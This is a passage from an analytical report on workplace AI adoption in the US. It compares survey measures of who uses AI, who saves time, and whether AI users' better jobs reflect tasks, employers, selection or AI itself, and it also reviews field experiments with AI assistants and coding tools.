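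Pollsters also differ in what they count as AI. The Census Bureau gave machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, so a nurse who dictates notes to a phone might count as a user. It also asked about a list of tasks, which probably reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. The Federal Reserve asked only about generative AI and told people to leave out AI answers in search engines. This may have excluded a lot of use, because looking for information or technical help was the most common of the Census Bureau's tasks, at 37% of workers.

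The Federal Reserve adapted its question from the Real-Time Population Survey but got a much lower result. It found that 25% of workers used generative AI in 2025, while the other survey's quarterly figures that year ranged from 33% to 41%. The Real-Time Population Survey excludes workers over 64, who use AI less, but this explains little of the gap. In the Federal Reserve's data, 13% of workers aged 60 and over had used generative AI. If they make up 15% of workers (an assumed share), excluding all of them would raise the overall rate to only 27%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the one-month limit, the instruction on search engines and differences in who answers each survey.

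Including the self-employed probably matters even less. The Northeastern survey includes them, along with gig and contract workers, while Gallup's quarterly survey and the study's AI figures leave them out. In the study's first round, about 13% of participants were not employees. Even if weekly AI use were 20 percentage points higher among these people, adding them would raise a 28% rate by less than three points. Adding them might also lower the rate, since the self-employed include roofers and delivery drivers as well as consultants.

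Surveys of businesses differ even more, because they can count firms or the people who work in them. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to senior leaders. These figures can all be true at once. If one company with 910 staff uses AI and nine companies with ten staff each do not, 10% of firms have adopted it and 91% of workers are at a firm that has. Allen concludes that differences in samples and in what gets counted are likely the main reason such estimates vary. Question framing and people's wish to look good may also contribute.

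### Who uses AI most

These differences in method change the overall rate of AI use much more than they change which groups use it more. Degree holders, white-collar workers and senior staff use AI more in every survey that compares them with others.

| Survey | Measure | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazer and colleagues | Monthly use | 74% (graduate degree) | 30% (high school) |
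| Federal Reserve | Generative AI in the past month | 43% (graduate degree) | 10% (high school or less) |
| Census Bureau | AI to interpret, translate or summarise | 46% (bachelor's or higher) | 16% (high school or less) |
| Groundwork Collaborative | Monthly use | 54% (white-collar) | 21% (blue-collar) |
| American Job Quality Study | Weekly use, estimated from published shares | 36% (quality job) | 23% (other job) |

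The gap by job quality is the narrowest in the table, partly because the study divides the whole workforce in two, while three of the other rows compare people at opposite ends of the education scale. But dividing all workers by education still gives a wider gap. In the Federal Reserve's data, at least 34% of workers with a bachelor's degree or more had used generative AI, compared with at most 20% of those without one. One measure is weekly and the other monthly, but AI use seems to follow education more closely than job quality. This would make sense if AI spreads mainly through certain kinds of work, which often but not always come with good pay and decent treatment.

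Higher earners are also more likely to use AI. Roughly half of workers earning $100,000 or more use it at least a few times a month, compared with about a quarter or fewer of those earning under $50,000, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026).

The Federal Reserve found that workers under 30 were less likely to have used generative AI (20%) than those aged 30 to 44 (31%) or 45 to 59 (28%). Young workers also hold fewer quality jobs, so it would be misleading to interpret the study's results by assuming that AI users are typically young. Men and women differ mainly in how often they use AI. Among people who have used it at work, the Census Bureau found that 30% of men and 17% of women used it every day of the previous week, while 29% of men and 32% of women did not use it at all that week.

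Gallup's quarterly series also tracks change over several years, which the study does not. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that between 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, the share using AI a few times a week or more rose from 17% to 51% among leaders, from 15% to 36% among managers and from 9% to 26% among employees who manage nobody. Gallup describes the gap between leaders and these employees as widening, and it did grow from 8 to 25 percentage points. But use roughly tripled in both groups, so leaders were still about twice as likely as these employees to use AI that often. Whether access to AI is becoming more unequal therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

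### Who gets the hours saved

The study's published figures show who uses AI but not how much each user gains. The Northeastern survey comes closest to measuring that. Lazer and colleagues define users as workers who use AI for work at least once a month. This group is 45% of workers and leaves out another 10% who have tried AI only once or twice. A third of all workers (33%) are users who say AI saves them at least an hour a week. Only 9% say it saves them eight hours or more, and these people account for over half of all the hours saved.

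The share of workers who save at least an hour varies widely:

| Group | Share of all workers saving at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 25% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 39% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 28% |
| Information and technology | 74% |
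| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Professional services | 50% |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality and service | 20% |

Time savings also rise steeply with seniority, according to the report's summary, which gives no figures for that comparison. In Gallup's series, 21% of leaders who use AI at least a few times a year said it had had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees who use it that often but manage nobody.

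Most of the difference by education comes from who uses AI. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% use AI monthly and 59% save at least an hour, so about 80% of users save that much time. For high school graduates the figures are 30% and 20%, or about 67% of users. If high school graduates used AI as much as people with graduate degrees but users saved time at the same 67% rate, 49% of high school graduates would save at least an hour, which would close about three-quarters of the gap. The remaining ten points reflect the higher share of users with graduate degrees who save time. The headline about uneven benefits is therefore right about both who uses AI and which users save time, but access and use matter more than differences among users.

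The figures on hours deserve more caution than the comparisons between groups. The sample came from an online marketplace for survey respondents rather than random selection, and people who take online surveys for a small reward may use AI more than other people do. Weighting by traits such as age and education can't fix that. Total hours also depend heavily on a few very large answers, which are the easiest to get wrong. The team also discloses that it used AI to compute figures and draft text.

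Census Bureau data suggest that the Northeastern survey probably overstates the number of very large time savings. Of the people who had used AI at work in the previous week, 25% told the Census Bureau it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% saved no time and 3% needed extra time. These users are about 39% of workers, so only about 6% of the workforce saved more than four hours. In the Northeastern survey, 9% saved at least eight, and a few months' growth in AI use could hardly explain the difference.

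The answers to the Census Bureau's survey still support the idea that a minority of workers gets most of the time saved. If we take the middle of each range and assume that people in the top group saved an average of between five and eight hours, the workers who saved three hours or more, about 12% of all workers, account for roughly 70% of the total.

By the same rough method, AI saves the average US worker, including non-users, between 43 and 53 minutes a week. The Real-Time Population Survey produced a similar estimate. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of hours. In a 40-hour week, that would be about two and a half hours of work with AI and 52 minutes saved. If both numbers are right, the work people do with AI takes about a quarter less time than it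 otherwise would. The Northeastern figures imply a saving of at least 58 minutes, assuming everyone in the 9% saved only eight hours and everyone else who saved time saved only one.

This agreement is partly due to the surveys' method. Both the Census Bureau and the Real-Time Population Survey asked AI users how many additional hours they would have needed without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that the answer options range from less than one hour to more than four, so neither survey distinguishes a worker who saves five hours from one who saves fifteen. Estimates from both surveys therefore rely on guesses about the workers who save the most time, and Northeastern finds that these workers account for most of the hours saved.

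Estimates that cover only users are higher. The 2.2% works out to about 5.5% of hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, when spread over only the 39% who used generative AI in the previous week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies and arrived at savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day, or three to five hours over a five-day week. Workers at these companies may save more than most, but they are hardly typical, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, has an interest in a high estimate.

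Time savings have grown since late 2024, when they were 1.4% of hours, but they barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2026 even though more people were using generative AI. Growth has also differed by occupation. Bick and colleagues found that workers in business and financial occupations saved 1.5% of hours in early 2025, slightly below the average for all workers, and 3.2% a year later, when the average was 2.2%. These surveys contain little other evidence that the gains themselves are diverging. This finding comes from a small part of the sample, though, and a few quarters of data from one group of occupations could easily be misleading.

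People are more positive about AI when asked a broad question than when asked about specific tasks. When the Federal Reserve asked generative AI users for a general opinion, 81% said it saves them time. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked 1,106 employed adults about particular tasks. Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. Both results can be true because AI can save workers time without doing so on every task.

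Workers may not keep the time AI saves them. Lazer and colleagues found that in workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Demanding employers may be quicker to adopt AI, so the difference doesn't prove that AI raised expectations.

### Who workers expect to benefit

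Most of the Groundwork poll is about expectations. When asked who will benefit from widespread use of AI at work, 51% of respondents said only or mostly business owners and executives, 27% said owners and workers equally, 6% said mostly or only workers, and 14% said nobody. Among workers with degrees, 46% expected AI to improve their own jobs by helping with some tasks, compared with 19% of those with a high school education.

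Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, published the results under the title "Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else". Alex Jacquez of Groundwork told Semafor that the findings were "yet another class divide for the American public". Ipsos surveyed a randomly recruited panel and published the question wording, so there is little reason to doubt the counts. A sponsor has more influence over which questions are asked and released, and Ipsos lists more than 20 other questions from the same poll as held for later.

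One of the released questions is slightly leading. Respondents had to choose between two statements about AI in US workplaces, one about freeing up time from repetitive tasks and one about "eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers", with no middle option, and 67% chose the second. When Ipsos asked the same people about AI's impact on their own line of work, 36% called it positive, 28% negative, and 34% saw no impact. People seem much more pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy than about its effect on their own work. The 51% figure is a forecast by people who mostly have no special knowledge of who will benefit, so it is good evidence of distrust but weak evidence of unequal gains.

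### Limits they share with the study

All of these surveys rely on workers' own accounts rather than timed work. The Federal Reserve suggests that users may be so positive because they take up generative AI in jobs where it is especially useful, or because they learn its advantages by using it. Its data fit both explanations. At Gallup, Kemp found that 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes reported a positive effect on their productivity, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Kemp notes, however, that people who see more value in AI may simply find more uses for it.

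The published results also compare different people at one time, or the whole workforce at several times. None of them tracks the same workers before and after they started using AI, so selection is as much a problem in these results as in the study.

Most of the results, like the study's, cover only people with jobs, but Groundwork's poll also includes jobseekers. In that poll, 41% of unemployed people thought AI was having a negative impact on their line of work, compared with 27% of those with jobs. Some of the unemployed may be blaming AI for a poor job market.

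## Why AI use is more common in better jobs

Weekly AI users are more likely than non-users to hold quality jobs (52% against 32%), and there are four possible reasons. Better jobs may involve tasks that suit AI. Better employers may supply AI tools, training and permission to use them. People who seek out AI may also be more likely to get good jobs. Finally, AI may improve the jobs of those who use it, which is the only one of these explanations that would make the gap a benefit of AI.

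All four could be true at once, but each would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Source of the gap | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Hardly any gap between users and non-users who do the same work |
| Employers | A gap between people who do the same work for different employers, but little between colleagues |
| People | A gap even between colleagues who do the same work, dating from before any of them used AI |
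| AI itself | Jobs that improve after people start using AI, and by more than the jobs of similar people who don't |

### Work that suits AI

The most detailed evidence on tasks comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can be asked about thousands of possible tasks, so workers in the Real-Time Population Survey first give their exact occupation and then see a list of its ten most important tasks, taken from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. They tick the tasks they regularly do, and then the ones they use generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it. The team ran these questions four times between August 2025 and May 2026, and the ranking of tasks stayed stable, which suggests that people were not ticking boxes at random.

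Adoption was highest in management and professional occupations, especially in business, finance and computing, and for tasks such as analysing data and writing. It was lowest in personal services and in work that involves handling equipment or dealing with people directly. So tasks must account for some of the gap in job quality. Dishwashers, for example, have little use for a chatbot and rarely earn $63,450 a year.

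Economists often predict AI use from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2025), an analysis for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reports that exposure is higher among better-paid US workers, depending on how AI is used. Pay counts twice in the American Job Quality Study's definition of a quality job, so this alone would put more AI users in quality jobs even if AI did not improve their jobs. Korean data fit this explanation. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that AI use at work rises with income and with an occupation's exposure, probably because high earners tend to do the office work that AI suits best.

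But exposure only moderately predicts who uses AI. The exposure scores that Bick and colleagues tested accounted for between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, and between 7% and 44% of the differences between tasks. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure predicts, perhaps because they have modest technology skills or face rules on privacy and compliance.

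Jobs where people use AI more than exposure predicts tend to offer a lot of autonomy, which is part of the definition of a quality job. People who decide how to do their work can choose to use a chatbot, so a good job could lead to AI use even if its tasks aren't especially suited to AI. In the study's 2025 round, 71% of employees agreed that they were free to decide how they work, compared with 55% in warehousing, according to Gallup.

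Bick and colleagues also found that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, and the same is true of most tasks. Occupation therefore can't fully explain who uses it. If 60% of workers used AI in one occupation and 20% in another of equal size, the difference between the occupations would account for only a sixth of the variation among individual workers (a variance of 0.04 between occupations out of 0.24 in total). An exposure score that explained half of the variation between occupations would explain about a twelfth of the variation among workers. When only one of two accountants with similar work uses AI, the reason could be the employer, the accountant or chance.

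Records of real chats are of limited use for studying tasks because the companies that hold them usually don't know the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. The team compared its survey with chat records from three companies, and no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4.

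The type of work might explain about half of the 20-point gap, though this is only a guess based on a rough calculation. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) put frequent AI use in early 2026 at about 45% in consulting and 20% in retail. In the study's 2025 round, 53% of employees in professional services and 26% in retail had quality jobs. If half the workforce were in each industry, 30% of professional services employees and 65% of retail employees never used AI (invented shares), and users and non-users within each industry were equally likely to have quality jobs, then about 45% of frequent users and 35% of non-users would have one, a gap of ten points. The true figure could be smaller because most industries lie between these extremes, or larger because detailed occupations differ more than industries do.

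### Employers that supply the tools

Workers use AI more in industries and countries where more firms use it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared a European survey of workers with the share of enterprises using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country, and found a correlation of 0.86. This could be because employers decide who gets the tools, or because both workers and firms adopt AI where the work suits it. A comparison between industries can't separate the two explanations. In the US, Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that people whose employer pays for their AI subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions. People who pay for their own subscription are in between, so both access and motivation matter.

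Makridis's paper, published by the Munich research network CESifo, has the most evidence on employers. It follows 33,743 US workers aged 20 to 65 in Gallup's Workforce Panel from 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and more than 60% of them answered at least twice. Makridis works for Gallup and several universities, and Gallup owns the data. Gallup also sells advice, so it benefits from a finding that managers determine whether AI is useful. However, the paper reports the estimates that weaken its argument next to those that support it.

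Makridis sorted workers into frequent users of AI (a few times a week or more), occasional users (a few times a month or a year) and everyone else. The paper labels this last group "never", although some of them use AI once a year or less. The table shows which group the workers from each group were in when Gallup next surveyed them.

| Group at one survey | Never at the next | Occasional at the next | Frequent at the next |
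|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.4% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Occasional | 17.5% | 54.6% | 27.9% |
| Frequent | 7.1% | 15.5% | 77.3% |

The share of occasional users who became frequent users rose from about one in five in 2024 to one in three in mid-2025, then fell to about one in four. Makridis concludes that these people, rather than new adopters, drove the growth in frequent use after 2024. Occasional users were more likely than people in the "never" group to become frequent users, but it is less clear that they account for more of the growth, because the "never" group is much larger. In late 2025, about 56 of every 100 workers were in the "never" group and 19 were occasional users. At the average rates in the table, roughly five people from each group would be frequent users by the next survey.

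A clear AI strategy had the strongest association with frequent AI use of all the factors Makridis examined. Workers who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after adjustment for demographics, survey date and workplace practices such as feedback and respect. A college degree was associated with a nine-point increase in the same analysis.

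The main estimate of 27 points probably overstates how much employers can do. Makridis left out occupation and industry, except in robustness checks, because many people's answers on them were missing. The estimate may therefore partly reflect that software firms have both AI strategies and programmers. Workers also report for themselves whether their organisation has a strategy, and those who use AI every day are more likely to know about it. Graduates were about ten points more likely than others to say that their organisation had a clear plan. Comparing colleagues' answers would help, but the panel doesn't identify employers.

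The same problem affects Gallup's figures on managers. In organisations that have adopted AI, 36% of employees strongly agree that their manager supports its use. Of these, 78% use AI frequently, compared with 44% of the others. Supportive managers may well encourage people to use AI, but a manager of analysts also has more reason to support it than a manager of cleaners.

### Training and a say over technology

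The study's sponsors believe that training and influence for workers would spread the benefits of AI more widely. Jobs for the Future wants employers to train all their workers to use AI and to consult them about it. It bases this partly on its own survey of 3,020 people aged 16 and over, which the research firm AudienceNet conducted in late 2025. Jobs for the Future's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026) reports that 36% of workers had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45% a year earlier.

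That figure seems to measure confidence rather than training. A chart in Jobs for the Future's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) shows that 36% of workers felt prepared to use AI effectively in 2025 (19% somewhat and 17% very), down from 45% in 2024 (25% and 20%). The neutral answer rose from 35% to 40%, which accounts for most of the drop. Meanwhile, AI training became more common. In 2024, 31% of workers said their employer offered it, and in the new survey 37% had received some. Confidence may have fallen because training isn't keeping up with the tools, or because AI has spread to workers who are less sure of themselves.

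The survey's breakdown by education is unusable as published. Among workers without a four-year degree, it puts the share who had received AI training at 31% overall, but at 34% for women and 42% for men. The overall figure can't be lower than both unless the group also includes a great many other workers, nearly all of whom had no training.

In the 2025 round of the American Job Quality Study, which has better figures on training in general, Gallup found that 59% of employees with graduate degrees had taken part in skills training their employer offered or paid for in the past year, compared with 32% of those with a high school education or less. If AI training follows the same pattern, it goes mostly to people who have the better jobs. The sponsors' case is probably strongest for clerical workers, whose tasks suit AI but who use it less than expected. If a lack of skills or unclear privacy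 rules are holding them back, a course and a plain statement of how they may use AI could help.

The case for influence is weaker. Jobs for the Future points out that 56% of workers in its survey said their employer had never consulted them about AI, and that in the 2025 study people with a lot of influence over technology were more than twice as likely to be highly satisfied with their jobs as people with none. But influence over technology is linked to satisfaction about as strongly as influence over anything else at work.

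| Area | Highly satisfied, with the influence they want | Highly satisfied, with less than they want |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 48% | 31% |
| New technology | 46% | 28% |
| Working conditions | 47% | 25% |

This looks more like a general effect of good employers, or of satisfied people answering more positively, than something specific to AI. Less educated workers also do not feel more excluded from decisions about technology. Among employees with a high school education or less, 53% said they had less influence than they should, compared with 55% of those with graduate degrees. A lack of influence is therefore unlikely to explain why graduates use AI so much more, although graduates may expect more influence in the first place.

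All these figures, like the 20-point gap, are associations. Employers that train and consult their staff are probably better employers in other ways, and they may choose to train the people whose work suits AI. An employer could test the effect of training by offering a course to a random half of its clerical staff and comparing the two halves. Training and consulting people would be fair even if it did little to narrow the gap, but fairness is a separate argument from spreading AI's benefits.

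### People who seek out AI

In the survey by Jobs for the Future, more respondents said they used AI at work on their own initiative than at their employer's direction, although the share using it at their employer's direction rose from 11% to 18%. Among those who wanted to learn more about AI, 62% planned to experiment on their own and 53% planned to watch online tutorials or take informal courses. Only 9% of respondents got information about AI from their employer.

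Workers who teach themselves new software may also be more likely to apply for promotion. *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 US citizens by graduate students at Washington University in St. Louis. Workers reported using AI to learn new skills, plan career moves and change fields. Ambitious workers like these might have found better jobs without AI, or AI might have helped them, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

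Makridis offers a more direct sign of selection. When Makridis compared different people, frequent users rated AI's effect on their productivity 1.1 standard deviations higher than people who rarely or never used it. Standard deviations measure how widely answers spread, and a person who moves up one from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution passes about a third of everyone. Comparing the same people at different times shrank the difference to between 0.2 and 0.4. Much of frequent users' enthusiasm therefore seems to come from who they are and what they do, rather than from using AI more often.

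Frequent users include worried workers as well as confident ones. Workers who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 points more likely to use AI frequently, after adjustment for education and other traits. This gives some support to Peck's claim that workers in jobs where AI is common worry about being replaced. It doesn't contradict the polls that found more fear among low-paid workers, because those polls didn't compare people with similar education.

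### Whether AI makes the job better

If AI caused the whole 20-point gap, it must have improved most users' jobs quickly. In Makridis's data, 12.1% of workers were frequent users in 2024 and 27.4% in early 2026, so more than half of the 2026 group must have been frequent users for less than two years.

Makridis also tested whether frequent AI use goes with better experiences at work. The outcomes were burnout, job satisfaction and engagement. Engagement combines four items: knowing what is expected, doing what one does best, having someone encourage one's development, and feeling that one's opinions count. The table compares frequent users with people who rarely or never use AI, in organisations with and without a clear AI strategy.

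| Comparison | Outcome | Without a clear strategy | With a clear strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | Engagement | −0.01 | +0.20 |
| Different people | Burnout | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Different people | Job satisfaction | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| People who changed employer | Burnout | +0.27 | +0.04 |
| People who changed employer | Job satisfaction | −0.24 | −0.02 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and those in the last column are sums of Makridis's estimates. Without a strategy, frequent users were no more engaged than the others and somewhat more burned out, but with one they were more engaged. The paper's abstract says that a clear strategy "tends to flip both signs", but the sum for burnout is still positive, though smaller.

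These comparisons could mislead, because well-run organisations may have both clear strategies and happy staff. Makridis therefore compared each person with themselves at other times, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people. The extra engagement associated with a clear strategy fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and the differences in burnout and satisfaction became too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of 0.06 would move a worker in the middle of the engagement ranking past two or three people in every hundred. Careless answers may explain some of the drop, because a worker who wavers between "a few times a week" and "a few times a month" appears to have changed their AI use. Even so, taking up AI seems to have done little for workers' engagement on average.

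The results for people who changed employer look stronger but are harder to interpret. Makridis inferred a change whenever someone's reported years in the job dropped by more than one, and the estimates are based on fewer than 4,000 answers. Someone who leaves a chaotic firm for a well-run one may get a clear AI strategy and less burnout at the same time, without either causing the other.

Trust in leaders made less difference to the link between AI use and engagement. When Makridis compared people with themselves, the engagement gain linked to frequent AI use was at most 0.05 larger for each standard deviation of extra trust, and there was no reliable change in burnout. The same increase in trust went with 0.42 more engagement whether or not people used AI. Among frequent users, it also went with reported productivity gains that were 0.61 to 0.72 larger, but that estimate is imprecise, and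 the link was close to zero when Makridis compared different people on the same scale.

Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* draws firmer conclusions from simpler comparisons. It reports that engagement is six points higher in organisations that have adopted AI, though Gallup acknowledges that the mix of industries may be part of the reason. Within those organisations, employees who use AI at least weekly are eight points more engaged than those who use it less, and Gallup says that here "AI use is more clearly the operating factor". That doesn't follow, because a hospital that has adopted AI employs both data analysts and porters, who differ in much more than their use of AI.

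National engagement has fallen while AI use has grown. Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, stresses communication and support from managers when organisations bring in AI. The fall in engagement is weak evidence that AI doesn't benefit new users, because even a real benefit to them would barely change the overall figure, as with the national share of quality jobs.

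Engagement also covers only part of the study's definition of job quality. It overlaps with development and voice but leaves out pay, safety and schedules, so AI could raise a worker's pay without making them more engaged.

### The test the study's panel allows

The study's panel could better test whether AI improves jobs, because it measures overall job quality and more than 11,000 people answered in both years. Gallup could take employees who did not have quality jobs and were not using AI in early 2025, then compare those who had become weekly users by early 2026 with those who still used no AI. It would match the two groups on occupation, pay, employer size, education, age and 2025 job score. If AI improves jobs, a larger share of the new users should have moved into quality jobs.

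Gallup did not ask about AI use in the 2025 round, so it would need another way to identify the people who started using AI afterwards. Some of the 11,000 probably took Gallup's regular workforce surveys in 2024 or 2025 and reported how often they used AI. Matching those answers to the study would show who started when. Otherwise the test has to wait for the 2027 round.

The panel is large enough to detect a big effect. If about 9,500 of the 11,000 are employees and 61% of them lacked quality jobs in 2025, the test would start with about 5,800 people. Suppose, for illustration, that 580 of them became weekly users and 2,900 still used no AI. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about five points, or nearly nine if Gallup could find earlier AI answers for only a third of these people.

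If AI caused the entire gap, the difference would be much larger than that. Of every 100 non-users, 68 lack a quality job, and 20 of those 68 would have to gain one for the group to match weekly users. That is 29% of them, so the difference would be 29 points if the effect arrived within a year. A difference near zero would rule out a large, quick effect, but not a slow one.

A positive result would need more checking. A receptionist who becomes an analyst may start using AI because the new job requires it, so Gallup should look separately at people who stayed in the same job. It should also recalculate the scores without the items on training and on influence over technology, which involve AI directly. Finally, it should check whether people who moved into quality jobs were more likely to take up AI afterwards.

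Gallup and its partners have not published a result of this kind. The findings they have released from following the same people over time are about changing employers. The Upjohn Institute's *AJQS Research*, which lists work that uses the study's data, includes papers on self-employment but none on AI. Judging by how much Makridis's estimates shrank in comparisons of the same people over time, the difference would probably be well below 29 points.

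## Experiments on who gains from AI tools

Makridis's comparisons of the same people over time remove fixed differences between workers, but they can't show whether AI use changed someone's work or a change in their work led them to use AI. An experiment in which an employer picks at random who gets an AI tool can distinguish the two. The people with the tool and those without it will be alike on average in ambition, tasks and managers, so any later difference between the groups comes from the tool or from chance.

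Random assignment deals with selection, the main worry about the 20-point gap in quality jobs between weekly AI users and non-users. But these experiments measured how fast or how well people did particular tasks, not the quality of their jobs. The results can show whether workers are right about what AI does for them and which workers gain most, but not whether AI turns a poor job into a quality job.

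### Access, use and the comparison group

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed a four-week trial from early 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 customer service agents, chosen at random from 5,940 who were in their first year on the job. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and what to do about it, and agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. On an average day they used it in about 29% of their chats, and 18% of those with access never used it.

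The trial therefore produced two sets of estimates for speed. Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. For agents who took up the assistant because they had access, going from no use to using it in every chat would cut those times by an estimated 27.6% and 4.1%. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool needs the smaller estimates, but the larger ones are closer to what a survey of AI users covers.

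Results also depend on which tools the comparison group can use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month randomised experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds generative AI to programs such as Word and Outlook. Workers without Copilot could still open ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effect of adding Copilot to the tools people already had, not the effect of having AI compared with having none.

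*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) measured how people spent their working time, which is hard to classify as a gain or a loss. Dillon and colleagues point out that good automatic summaries could let workers skip meetings, or could make meetings so useful that people hold more of them. So a worker whose meeting hours go up may be better off.

The best-known study of AI at work, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), uses data from 2020 and 2021 on a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant in stages. The study is not a randomised experiment, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* explains, researchers can compare workers who have the tool with similar workers who are still waiting for it. This comparison is sound as long as the order of the rollout was unrelated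 to which workers were about to improve anyway. If managers had started with their most promising teams, the tool would seem more effective than it was.

### Who gains among people doing the same job

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise the call-centre results in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, and the most experienced gained little. According to Ni and colleagues, the evidence is consistent with the assistant passing on the best agents' habits to everyone else, which would leave experts little to learn from it.

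At Alibaba, the weakest agents also gained the most. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the month before the trial. In the lowest fifth, access to the assistant shortened chats by 5.7% and raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back within three days with the same problem. These agents handled several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have led them to spend longer in other chats while a customer waited.

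The effects on ratings look too large, however. Ratings for the lowest fifth of agents with the assistant rose 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of the assistant equals that entire rise. But people picked out for an unusually bad month usually do better the next month through luck alone, just as those picked out for a good month do worse. Comparing them with similar agents who lacked the assistant should remove that effect, leaving an estimate smaller than the full rise. If the method missed some of it, both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top are exaggerated. The speed results are less prone to this problem because Ni and colleagues sorted agents by ratings, not speed.

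*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three workplace experiments covering 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. The experiments tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested how to complete a line or block of code. Developers who used it finished 26% more pull requests, batches of code they submit for colleagues to review. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

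At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently completed 39% more pull requests with the tool, compared with 13% more for those who had been there longer. A gap that large would appear about one time in five even if length of service had no effect. Two other measures of output showed the same pattern, but they come from the same developers, so they aren't independent confirmation. By the end of the period, 82% of the newer staff had adopted the tool, compared with 72% of the longer-serving staff.

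A newer Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), complicates this. It followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, when they had access to Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. These coding agents carry out a series of steps on their own instead of completing lines of code. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain did not clearly fade over the four months.

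Engineers chose whether to use the agents, so this is not a randomised experiment. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used the output of engineers who never used the agents to estimate what adopters would have produced without them. As a check, they ran the same calculation for a date in October 2025, before the rollout, and found no effect, which is reassuring. But all three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the company that makes one of the two agents. Merged pull requests are also an imprecise measure of output, because they can be large or trivial.

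Gains were larger for junior engineers and senior managers than for mid-level engineers. But junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, while engineers one grade above mid-level were more likely to try it. One engineer in the company's internal survey thought the agents suited senior developers because they can split a job into pieces and judge the results. The earlier autocomplete tool required less of that skill, which may be why newer staff adopted it more readily, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

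Cruces and colleagues list several cases where stronger workers gained more. One study of more than 160,000 software developers found gains mainly among experienced developers. In a field experiment in Kenya, AI business advice made no significant difference to entrepreneurs' revenue and profit on average, but those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. A wrong answer to a customer's question becomes clear within a minute or so, but bad business advice can take months to become apparent, and a struggling owner may be less able to spot it.

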